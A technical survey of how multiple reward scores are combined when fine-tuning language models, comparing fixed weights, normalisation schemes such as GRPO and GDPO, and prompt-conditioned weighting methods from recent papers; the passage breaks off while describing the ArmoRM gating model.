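# Fixed preference weights versus prompt-conditioned weights in multi-reward fine-tuning of language models

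## How several rewards become one training signal

Multi-reward fine-tuning adjusts a pretrained language model to do well on several measures of quality at once, such as helpfulness, safety and brevity. A developer has the model answer a large set of prompts, scores each answer on every measure, and changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the training algorithm requires a single number per answer, most developers multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Researchers disagree about whether those weights should be the same for every prompt.

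The table has two prompts, a calculus exercise and a question about how many sleeping tablets a person can take at once. Each prompt has two candidate answers, with scores from 0 to 1 invented for illustration. The last three columns give the weighted sum of the scores under three choices of weights, with the helpfulness weight first.

| Prompt | Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.8 |
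|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | Worked solution | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Calculus | Final result only | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Tablets | A number, nothing else | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Tablets | Labelled dose, warning about alcohol | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

With equal weights, the worked solution and the careful answer about the tablets both win, which is presumably what the developer wants. If the weights favour helpfulness, the bare number wins. If they favour safety, the student no longer gets the worked solution because of a difference of a tenth of a point.

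Equal weights got both prompts right, and any safety weight between one third and three quarters would have done the same. Fixed weights do not force the same kind of answer on every prompt, because the scores already differ from prompt to prompt. Trouble starts when the scores mislead. Suppose the exercise is about how fast a poison breaks down in the blood, and the safety scorer therefore gives the worked solution 0.3 instead of 0.9. For that solution to win, the safety weight has to be below 0.3. For the careful tablet answer to win, it has to be above one third. No single weight manages both, while a weight that changes with the prompt can. (So could a better safety scorer.)

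### Where the scores come from

Many of the scores come from a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a number $r(x,y)$. Human labellers look at pairs of responses and pick the better one, and the developer fits the network to their choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in this form:

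$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 1 between two rewards means a 73 per cent chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means 88 per cent. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over the recorded pairs, where $y^+$ is the response the labeller chose and $y^-$ is the other response.

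The predicted choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to the tablet question leaves the predicted choices unchanged. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that two reward functions that differ by a term depending only on the prompt imply the same preferences and, in the ideal case, lead to the same fine-tuned model. The level of a reward model's score on a given prompt is therefore arbitrary unless it is fixed by convention. This matters for any method that treats a high score on an objective as a sign that the objective is important.

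Other scores come from rules. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train models on mathematics problems with accuracy, conciseness and clarity as objectives. A simple check gives a score of 0 or 1 on each objective.

Whatever their origin, the $K$ scores of one response form its reward vector. Turning the vector into a single number is called scalarisation, and the standard way is the weighted sum, here in the notation of Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*:

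$$r_{w}(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x,y), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The weights are hard to interpret unless the scores share a scale. If helpfulness scores range over ten points and safety scores over one, equal weights give helpfulness most of the influence. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by rescaling each reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the dataset.

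### The objective and its optimum

Fine-tuning does not simply maximise the weighted sum. A reward model is only accurate on text resembling what it was trained on, and a language model that chases its score without restraint can drift off into odd text or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. With the language model written as a policy $\pi$, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, the KL-regularised objective is

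$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_w(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues give it for a single reward, and *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) has the version for a weighted sum:

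$$\pi^*_w(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)\Big)$$

The optimal policy gives each response a probability equal to the reference model's probability for it, multiplied by the exponential of the weighted reward over $\beta$ and divided by $Z(x)$, the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody computes $Z(x)$ in practice, since the total runs over every possible response. Training uses sampled responses and only approaches the optimum.

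In the tablets example, suppose the reference model gives only the two answers, each half the time. With equal weights and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model gives the careful answer 82 per cent of the time. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the same $\beta$, that falls to 23 per cent. With equal weights and $\beta = 1$, it is 54 per cent, close to the reference model's 50 per cent.

Only the ratio of the weights to $\beta$ matters in the formula, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving $\beta$. This is a good reason to make the weights sum to one. If their total varied between prompts, the strength of the penalty would vary too, and any gain might come from that. The formula also treats each prompt separately, so new weights for the tablet question would not change the best answers to the calculus exercise. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so training on one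 does affect the other.

Training with the wrong weights lowers the objective by an amount Liu and colleagues call the alignment gap. For a given prompt, the gap is the value of the objective, computed with the right weights, under the best policy for those weights minus its value under the actual policy. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) includes a short proof that, up to a constant, the objective equals minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the policy $\pi$ to the optimum $\pi^*$, so the gap is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. If equal weights are right for the tablet question and the developer trained with 0.8 and 0.2, the gap at $\beta = 0.1$ is about 0.08, roughly half the difference in weighted score between the two answers. The definition assumes that each prompt has right weights.

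### The Pareto front

The Pareto front describes the available trade-offs without picking any weights. An outcome is on the front if no other available outcome is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy case with one prompt, two rewards and three possible responses, which have reward vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). All three are on the front. The balanced response has the highest weighted reward when the weight on the first reward is between 0.25 and 0.75, and one of the other two does outside that range.

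If the balanced response instead scores (0.4, 0.4), neither of the others beats it on both rewards, so it is still on the front among single responses. But no weighted sum will select it, because one of the extremes always scores at least 0.5. One objection that Lu and colleagues raise to fixed weights is that a weighted sum cannot reach the parts of a front that curve inwards, as in this example.

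How much the objection matters depends on what the points represent. A model that gives each extreme response half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both rewards than (0.4, 0.4), so allowing randomisation removes the inward curve. Lu and colleagues consider the outcomes that a network's parameters can reach, which need not fill every such gap.

### Comparing responses within a group

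Many current training runs put the weighted sum through one more step. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each of them, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

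The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes response $i$ more or less likely, and how strongly. Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) train a second network to estimate the expected score, while GRPO uses the group average instead. The original experiments drew 64 responses per question and added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses the same group formula but omits the KL term, so the closed-form optimum above does not describe the outcome of such a run.

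The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends only on how a response compares with other responses to the same prompt. In a group of two, the better response gets +1 and the worse one −1 (using the population standard deviation), whether their rewards differ by 0.15 or by 5. Multiplying all the weights by ten therefore leaves the advantages unchanged.

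The division also separates the weight that a developer writes down from the influence an objective actually has. Put the weighted sum into the formula, and objective $k$ contributes

$$\frac{w_k\,\big(r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)\big)}{\mathrm{std}(r_w)}$$

to the advantage of response $i$. If all 64 solutions to the calculus exercise score 1.0 on safety, the numerator for safety is zero, and safety has no influence on that prompt's update even with a nominal weight of 0.8. The influence that remains after normalisation, allowing for how much an objective's scores vary, is its effective weight. Under GRPO, effective weights change from prompt to prompt even when the written ones never do.

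### Four ways of setting the weights

Fixed weights are a single vector $w$ used for every prompt throughout training. Liu and colleagues typically use uniform weights, $1/K$ for each objective, which require no tuning. The best constant weights are the fixed weights that do best on the developer's chosen measure, and finding them costs money. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) remark in the preprint of *Conditioned Language Policy* that developers often identify weights through several expensive fine-tuning runs. A method that beats uniform weights has not necessarily beaten the best constant ones.

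Three other practices differ from using fixed weights, and researchers use words like "adaptive" and "dynamic" for all three. Prompt-conditioned weights are a function $w(x)$ of the prompt, computed by a small network called a gate or an adapter, as in the method of Liu and colleagues. User-specified weights come from the person using the finished model, who can ask for more safety or brevity without retraining. Training-time reweighting changes the weights during training according to learning progress or reward statistics, as in the method of Lu and colleagues.

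*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) divides user-steerable methods into parameter-based and prompt-based conditioning. The term "prompt-based" can be confusing. It means that the weights appear as text in front of the prompt, but the user still chooses them, and they are not inferred from the question. In the paper's own method, the reward models receive the prompt without that text.

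Rewards-in-Context, by Yang and colleagues, is a prompt-based method. It scores every response in an existing dataset, adds the scores to the prompt, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the response from that prompt. The model learns, for example, what a response with high helpfulness and middling harmlessness looks like. A further stage prompts the model for responses with near-maximum scores, discards those that fall below a threshold on every reward, and trains on the rest. When someone uses the model, a formula converts their weights into target scores. With two objectives, a weight of 0.5 or more sets the target to the maximum score, and a weight of 0.2 sets it 40 per cent of the way up the range.

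On Llama-2 7B with two objectives, the whole procedure took 153 GPU hours, including two rounds of that further stage. Training five separate models by reinforcement learning, one for each weighting, took 1,477 GPU hours in total. Yang and colleagues also report that their method achieved better trade-offs than the separate models on both an assistant task and a summarisation task. They leave more context-dependent adjustments to future work.

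In Conditional Language Policy, Wang and colleagues apply the user's reward weights mainly to the network's parameters. They keep a copy of some or all of the parameters for each reward and average the copies according to those weights. Rewarded Soups, an earlier method, also averages copies, but it trains each copy on its own reward and never trains the mixtures. Wang and colleagues instead draw random weights at every training step, build the mixture for those weights, and update it on the rewards combined with the same weights.

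The toy case with three responses shows why training on mixed weightings helps. Models trained on one reward each learn only the extreme responses, and mixing their output scores cannot produce the balanced one. In summarisation experiments with T5 models, mostly with 220 million parameters, the versions that copied all the parameters or only the attention layers gave better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups over most of the range of weightings. With three rewards, Rewarded Soups still did better at the extreme weightings, where it amounts to training on a single reward.

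Results like these are good evidence that one model can serve many weightings, but they don't show that different prompts need different weightings. Each point on the curves that Yang and colleagues plot is an average over 2,000 test prompts, all answered under the same weights. Training-time reweighting doesn't settle the question either. If every prompt in a batch gets the same weights at a given step, any improvement comes from the order in which the model learned things or from the final reward weights, not from matching weights to prompts. Even good results from an adapter would be inconclusive, because they might come from a better average weighting, which fixed reward weights could reproduce.

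A single paper sometimes mixes these practices. In one set of experiments, Liu and colleagues use their adapter to choose which weights the model trains on, then test the finished model with equal weights on every prompt. The model beats Rewards-in-Context on most scores. Neither model had prompt-specific weights at test time, so the comparison measures a way of choosing training examples.

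## The case for fixed weights

With fixed weights, a few numbers specify the whole trade-off. Ten objectives need only nine, because the weights sum to one. Prompt-conditioned weights come from a gate, and even a simple one, a single linear layer that turns a 4,096-number summary of the prompt into ten weights, has about 41,000 parameters. The developer has to find data to train the gate on, and then test how it behaves on prompts unlike that data.

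The nine numbers are also easy to interpret. Weights of 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.75 for safety mean that one point of safety is worth three points of helpfulness on every prompt. An auditor who thinks this rate is wrong can test another by recomputing the weighted sums for stored, scored responses and reading the pairs whose order changes. A gate sets a different rate for each prompt, so the auditor has to sample prompts and may miss the troublesome ones.

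A gate is also a second model that can fail. Suppose it misclassifies the question about sleeping tablets as a pharmacology exercise and cuts the safety weight to 0.2. Even if the safety scorer works perfectly, training now favours an answer that gives only the number. Fixed weights can also be wrong, but the same error applies to every prompt, so it is easier to notice. A developer who only wants to maximise the average of one agreed weighted sum has little reason to train on any other weights.

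### Constants in multi-task learning

Some of the evidence that fixed weights work well comes from multi-task learning, an older field in which one network learns several tasks at once. The simplest method is to minimise the sum of the tasks' losses. Researchers proposed many specialised optimisers to improve on this method. One of them, PCGrad, finds pairs of tasks whose gradients conflict and removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. Most of these optimisers need a separate gradient for every task, while minimising the sum needs only one.

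Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared several of these optimisers with a sum in which every weight was fixed at one, without tuning. Once the sum was combined with the usual protections against overfitting, such as dropout and early stopping, no specialised optimiser consistently beat it in supervised or reinforcement learning. On a simple two-task image benchmark, the confidence intervals over ten runs overlapped for every method. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the optimisers had worked partly by reducing overfitting.

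*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) reports large experiments on language and vision tasks in which specialised multi-task optimisation methods gave no improvement beyond what ordinary training on a weighted average of the losses could achieve. Kurin and colleagues describe the result as showing that tuning the constant weights was enough to match the specialised methods.

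Neither paper tested prompt-conditioned weights or dealt with reward models fitted to human preferences, but their lesson about baselines still applies. An adaptive method may beat fixed weights only because the fixed weights were chosen carelessly.

### Choosing the constants

Developers usually start with uniform weights. They can then run a grid search, trying many weightings and keeping the one that does best. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 weightings of two objectives, 66 of three and 92,378 of ten. Testing how well a weighting ranks stored responses takes almost no compute, but fine-tuning a model for each weighting takes much more. The Llama-2 experiments of Yang and colleagues used roughly 295 GPU hours per run, so at that rate the 66 runs for three objectives would take about 19,500 GPU hours.

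Regression on human preferences avoids the search. The developer keeps the reward models as they are and fits the weights to labellers' choices, using the Bradley-Terry model on the weighted sum:

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^- \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\big[r_k(x,y^+) - r_k(x,y^-)\big]\Big)$$

This is a logistic regression with one coefficient per objective. If the coefficients are 6 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, a point of helpfulness sways labellers as much as two points of safety, and the weights are two thirds and one third. The total of 9 reflects how consistently the labellers follow the scores, and the developer can absorb it into $\beta$. If labellers care more about safety on medical questions than on essays, the fitted weights are a compromise that depends on how many of each the dataset contains.

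Li, Chen and colleagues set the constants without fitting them to anyone's choices in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025), and published the method as *ENCORE* in 2026. Each of their reward model's ten outputs scores a response from 0 to 1 on one safety rule, such as not stereotyping people. To build the training data, they had Llama 3 70B rate both responses in about 70,000 pairs. For each rule, they measured how often people preferred the higher-rated response, and the entropy of the ratings. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common.

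Rules with higher entropy were worse at predicting the human choice, with a correlation of −0.93 across the ten rules. It was −0.89 when the researchers used twenty rules and a smaller rating model on one of the two source datasets. ENCORE therefore gives high-entropy rules less weight:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/T}}$$

Here $H_k$ is the entropy of rule $k$ and $T$ is a constant, normally 2. With $T = 2$, a rule with an entropy of 1 gets 1.65 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2. If the rating model uses only eleven levels (0, 0.1, ..., 1), no rule can get more than about 3.3 times the weight of another, so ENCORE is a fairly small correction to uniform weights.

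Li and colleagues argue that a rule whose ratings are spread evenly is close to guessing. They prove that if such a rule starts with a weight near zero, fitting the weights to preferences will keep it there. But they assume in the proof that the rule does not rate better responses above worse ones, which high entropy doesn't imply. A rule that spread good responses evenly over the top half of the scale and bad ones evenly over the bottom half would have maximum entropy and perfect accuracy. A rule that gave every response a 1 would have zero entropy and the largest weight, though it wouldn't distinguish good responses from bad ones, but Li and colleagues think constant ratings are unlikely in practice. The method therefore depends on the measured correlation between entropy and accuracy, which a developer would have to check again for objectives other than safety rules.

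They tested ENCORE on the safety section of RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. ENCORE scored 88.5 per cent, compared with 86.0 for a gate, 85.5 for uniform weights and 84.2 for random weights. Nearly all of ENCORE's lead came from one of the five sets of prompts, where it scored 91.9, compared with 79.4 for uniform weights and 77.2 for the gate. On a set of prompts that the model should answer, the gate scored slightly higher than ENCORE. The comparison measured the accuracy of the reward models and did not include training a language model on any of them.

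Li and colleagues also claim that weights found by search or by a trained network "often generalize poorly" and need recalibrating for each new dataset. This is plausible, but their main comparison does little to support it, because the gate scored half a point higher than uniform weights. ENCORE's own weights also come from the ratings in one dataset.

A simple average can also beat calculated fixed weights. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined two reward models that score answers to questions about images and text. They compared a simple average with weights based on each model's accuracy on 1,000 sampled examples, and with weights based on the average gap between each model's scores for the better and worse responses. On the image benchmarks, the simple average scored 82.6, against 81.2 and 80.4 for the calculated weights. On text it scored 80.7, against 77.6 and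 77.7, though the better model alone scored 81.1.

All three combinations used fixed weights, and the two models estimated the same thing, so the result provides little evidence about trading helpfulness against safety. It does show that weights that look sensible can be worse than no weights. Zhang and colleagues also suggest using one reward model for text-only prompts and another for prompts with images, which is a prompt-conditioned rule simple enough to write by hand.

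### The same weight can have different effects

Even with equal weights, an objective whose scores barely vary on a prompt has little effect on the update for that prompt. Its effect also depends on where in the calculation normalisation happens.

GRPO divides the summed reward by a single standard deviation, so a point of safety keeps its price in points of helpfulness. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each objective separately before adding:

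$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

A second normalisation, across the whole batch, keeps the advantages at a stable size without changing the balance between objectives. Each raw score is multiplied by $w_k/\mathrm{std}(r_k)$. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the standard deviations on a prompt are 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.05 for safety. The multipliers are then 2.5 and 10, or 0.2 and 0.8 when rescaled to sum to one, so a point of safety counts as much as four points of helpfulness. On a prompt with the two standard deviations swapped, it would count as much as a quarter of a point of helpfulness.

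The effective weights look different:

| Method | Relative weight per raw point (helpfulness / safety) | Effective weight (helpfulness / safety) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the summed reward | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| GDPO | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

Under GRPO, a typical difference in helpfulness moves the total four times as far as a typical difference in safety, while under GDPO the two move it equally. GRPO keeps constant how much a point of each reward adds to the total and lets the reward's influence vary between prompts, while GDPO does the reverse. Anyone auditing the written weights therefore has to know which algorithm used them.

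Liu, Dong and colleagues designed GDPO because normalising the sum of the rewards discards information. For example, two responses might be scored on two rewards that are each 0 or 1, with the first response earning neither. GRPO then gives the second response the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. Before its batch normalisation step, GDPO gives it twice as much advantage for earning both as for earning one.

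The comparison between GDPO and GRPO used equal reward weights. In a tool-calling task with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO achieved an average accuracy of 32.8 per cent, compared with 30.2 per cent for GRPO, and formatted 80.7 per cent of outputs correctly, compared with 76.3 per cent, averaged over five runs. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so some of the benefit may have come from putting them on the same scale. Differences in scale don't explain the improvement in the mathematics task, where both rewards were 0 or 1. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 29.4 per cent of problems from the AIME competition when trained with GDPO, compared with 23.1 per cent with GRPO, and broke the length limit less often.

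GDPO does worse than simply adding the scores on the calculus exercise and the tablet question. When a group contains only two kinds of answer, normalising each reward separately makes the difference between them the same size for every reward. On the calculus exercise, a safety difference of 0.1 counts for as much as a helpfulness difference of 0.3. The worked solution therefore wins only if helpfulness has the larger weight, while the careful answer about the tablets wins only if safety does. No fixed weights get both right, although equal weights did when the scores were simply added. Separate normalisation makes most sense for rewards such as a format check, where any difference is meaningful, because a small difference from a learned scorer may be noise.

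When a language model does the grading, noise in its scores affects how much each criterion contributes to the total reward. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied rewards based on a rubric, a list of criteria against which a judge model grades each response. For each criterion, they measured the reward gain, which is the gap between the judge's average score for responses that truly meet the criterion and its average score for those that do not. A criterion with weight $w_k$ and gain $\Delta_k$ affects the total in proportion to $w_k\Delta_k$, so criteria with equal weights but different gains again contribute unequally.

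To correct for unequal gains, Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores so that every criterion had the same gain. They used the true labels, which a developer would not normally have, and the rankings still became less accurate. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the judge, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 per cent on another. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the errors in that criterion's scores. GDPO divides by the spread of the scores instead, but it carries the same risk.

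Leaving the criterion weights equal and limiting extreme scores did help. For each group of responses, Fan and colleagues find the centre of the low scores and the centre of the high scores, and clip any score outside that range to the nearer end. They used GRPO to train Mistral-7B three times on each of three versions of the reward, all with equal weights. On WritingBench, a test of writing quality, the model scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores, 48.5 after training on scores converted to probabilities, and 52.2 after training on clipped scores.

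They also compared equal weights with the importance weights supplied with one dataset and with weights that a small network computes from the judge's scores and the types of criteria. The supplied weights lowered accuracy in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. The network's weights raised it in nine of ten, by 0.4 to 5.2 percentage points. But the correct ranking in this test depends only on how many criteria each response meets, so every criterion is equally important by construction. That puts the supplied weights at a disadvantage and suggests that the network learned which of the judge's scores to trust rather than which criteria matter more for a prompt.

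Other researchers have used GDPO to train a model that rewrites prompts for image generators (*APE*, 2026) and a search agent (*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, 2026). It has also become a baseline for newer adaptive methods. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that fixed weights ignore how close an objective already is to its maximum. Their method lowers an objective's weight as its average score rises. They report better correctness than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, with one training run per configuration. Xin and colleagues asked whether better-tuned fixed weights would have matched earlier adaptive methods, and the same question applies here.

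### Fixed rules that are not weighted sums

A fixed weight is easy to tune only if changing it changes the model's behaviour. In the mathematics experiments of Liu, Dong and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. The length objective was much easier than correctness, and in a similar run with the smaller DeepSeek model, the length reward was near its maximum within about 100 of the 500 training steps. Once every response in a group is short enough, all of them earn the same length reward, so there is no difference for the length weight to scale.

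They kept the weights but changed the rule so that an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, while the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent before training. Lowering the length weight also began to have a steady, predictable effect. The rule is the same for every prompt, but it doesn't reward brevity on problems the model can't yet solve.

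Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, get a similar shift of emphasis by bending the scores. They start from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe goods that are precious when scarce and worth less and less as a person gets more of them. Their transformation of a reward $r$ is

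$$f(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r-t+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r > t \\[2mm] b\,(r-t) & \text{if } r \le t \end{cases}$$

with a logarithm, $\ln(r-t+1)$, in the first line when $\gamma = 1$. The threshold $t$ marks a satisfactory score, $b$ sets the penalty for falling short of it, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly further gains lose their value.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied the best settings from a small search, $t=0$, $b=2$ and $\gamma=1$, to the harmlessness score and left helpfulness unchanged. When the harmlessness score is below zero, a small gain in it is worth twice as much as an equal gain in helpfulness (a relative weight of 0.67). At a score of 1 it is worth half as much (0.33), and at 3 a quarter as much (0.20). Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards safety on prompts where its answers are dangerous and weakly where they are already safe, without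 a network to classify the prompts.

They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, once with this reward and once with a plain sum of the two scores, and a larger Gemma model judged the answers. Excluding ties, the model trained with the transformed reward won 75 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness and 52 per cent on helpfulness. The result is encouraging, but the transformation's parameters were chosen on validation data, while the plain sum used equal, untuned weights. A plain sum with a larger harmlessness weight might have achieved some of the same gain.

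The threshold is also a problem because the level of a reward model's scores on a given prompt is arbitrary. A score of zero may mean "barely acceptable" for one prompt and something else for another. Such shifts don't affect how a weighted sum compares answers to the same prompt, but they can affect how a rule with a threshold does.

Using a nonlinear function of the scores doesn't fix the exercise about how fast a poison breaks down either. The worked solution scores 0.9 for helpfulness and, because of the scorer's mistake, 0.3 for safety. The bare number of tablets has the same scores, so any rule that uses only the scores must give both answers the same reward. To rank the answers to both prompts correctly, that reward would have to be higher than the reward for the poison exercise's bare result (0.6 for helpfulness, 1.0 for safety) and lower than the reward for the careful tablet answer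 (0.6 and 0.9). The rule would then have to give the bare result a lower reward than the careful tablet answer, even though it has the same helpfulness score and a higher safety score. To avoid this, a developer has to repair the safety scorer or let the reward depend on something besides the scores, such as the prompt.

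## The case for inferring weights from the prompt

Researchers who recommend prompt-conditioned weights think that safety, helpfulness and style matter by different amounts in different conversations, so they would want the weights to vary even if the scorers were accurate.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, call fixed coefficients too rigid. They want a large safety weight on prompts that easily trigger unsafe answers, so that unsafe answers rank below safe ones. They argue that safety is less relevant on a maths problem, where helpfulness should come first. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, describe two failures of a fixed balance in models that read both images and text. An overcautious model refuses harmless questions, and a model trained for helpfulness goes along with a harmless-sounding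 question about a dangerous picture. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, extend the argument to quality, since maths needs strict logic while creative writing needs stylistic variety.

The maths example is weaker than it looks, because the safety weight has no effect when all the sampled answers are equally safe. Cutting the weight from 0.5 to 0.1 helps only if the safety scores differ for no good reason, as on the poison exercise, or if a real difference is too small to justify denying the student a worked solution. A large fixed safety weight would be enough if all the prompts were risky. The case for inferring weights therefore depends on the dataset containing both prompts that need a large safety weight and prompts on which that weight does damage.

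Liu and colleagues, who designed the Preference Orchestrator, also argue that users often struggle to specify weights. Someone asking for advice on a sensitive political topic, for example, would have to say how much honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness should each count. They also say that steerable methods like Rewards-in-Context waste compute by training on randomly drawn preferences, many of which make no sense for the prompt. These are good reasons not to ask users for weights, but a developer can also avoid asking them by choosing constants, and the wasted compute is only a problem for models that have to follow many different weightings.

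### Switches written by hand

*Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models that Meta trained for its chat model, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A pair like this allows the simplest kind of prompt-conditioned weighting, a hard switch. On risky prompts, the safety score gets a weight of 1 and the helpfulness score gets 0, and on all other prompts the weights are reversed.

A hard switch ranks the answers to the calculus exercise and the tablet question correctly, and those to the poison exercise too if it treats that exercise as maths. If it reacts to the word "poison" instead, the worked solution scores 0.3 and the bare result scores 1.0, so training again favours the bare result. A switch, or any more elaborate gate, can therefore correct the safety scorer only if it recognises harmless prompts better than the scorer does.

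A hard switch uses only the safety model's score on a risky prompt, so that model also has to distinguish useful safe answers from useless ones. Meta trained its safety model on 90% safety and harmlessness data and 10% helpfulness data, which should help with this. It trained its helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness data and an equal amount drawn from the safety and open-source datasets. Most of the extra work is training the second reward model and collecting its labels. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for the two models. The switch itself adds almost no computation if people tag the training prompts in advance, and both reward models can stay frozen while the language model trains.

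Sun, Ma and Yu (2026), in *STAR-OPD*, use a gentler switch for a narrower task. They train a 4-billion-parameter model to extract opinions from product reviews. If a reviewer complains that a bag's zipper got stuck, the model should output the zipper as the target, hardware quality as the aspect, "got stuck" as the opinion, and a negative sentiment. Reviews that mention parts of a product are harder, because small models attach the wrong aspect to a part or invent parts that the review never mentions. Sun and colleagues therefore have two columns of weights:

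| Reward | What it measures | Default | Likely product-part review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base match | Targets, aspects and sentiments that match the reference labels | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Binding | Target and aspect correct together | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Grounding | Extracted targets that appear in the review | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Category | Probability that a larger teacher model gives to the chosen aspect | 0.20 | 0.15 |
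| Format | Valid output | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The teacher, a fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters, labels the training reviews, and its labels determine which column of weights applies. Sun and colleagues chose the weights on validation data by changing one coefficient at a time. They report that the method was fairly stable when they moved the weights by 0.05. The two columns differ by the same amount, so switching between them probably makes little difference, although it changes four weights at once.

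The second column takes almost no extra compute, because the method already requires the teacher's labels. Preparing the teacher took about 14 hours on four A100 GPUs, and training the smaller model with the teacher frozen took about 24 hours on the same hardware. The finished model runs without the teacher or the preference weights.

### A gate trained on human choices

Hand-written switches only work for categories the developer thought of. Wang and colleagues instead learn the weights from recorded preferences, in a reward model called ArmoRM. They freeze an existing reward model built on Llama-3 8B. For each prompt and response, the frozen network produces a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises the text. A single linear layer turns this list into 19 scores for objectives such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.

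They fit this layer to ratings from eight datasets rather than to comparisons, because comparisons discard information. A comparison records only that the second response won, whether the two responses were rated 1 and 5 or 2 and 3.

Most of the 19 scores rise with the length of the response. The gate can't correct for this, because its weights are never negative, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective before applying the weights:

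$$r'_k(x,y) = r_k(x,y) - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)$$

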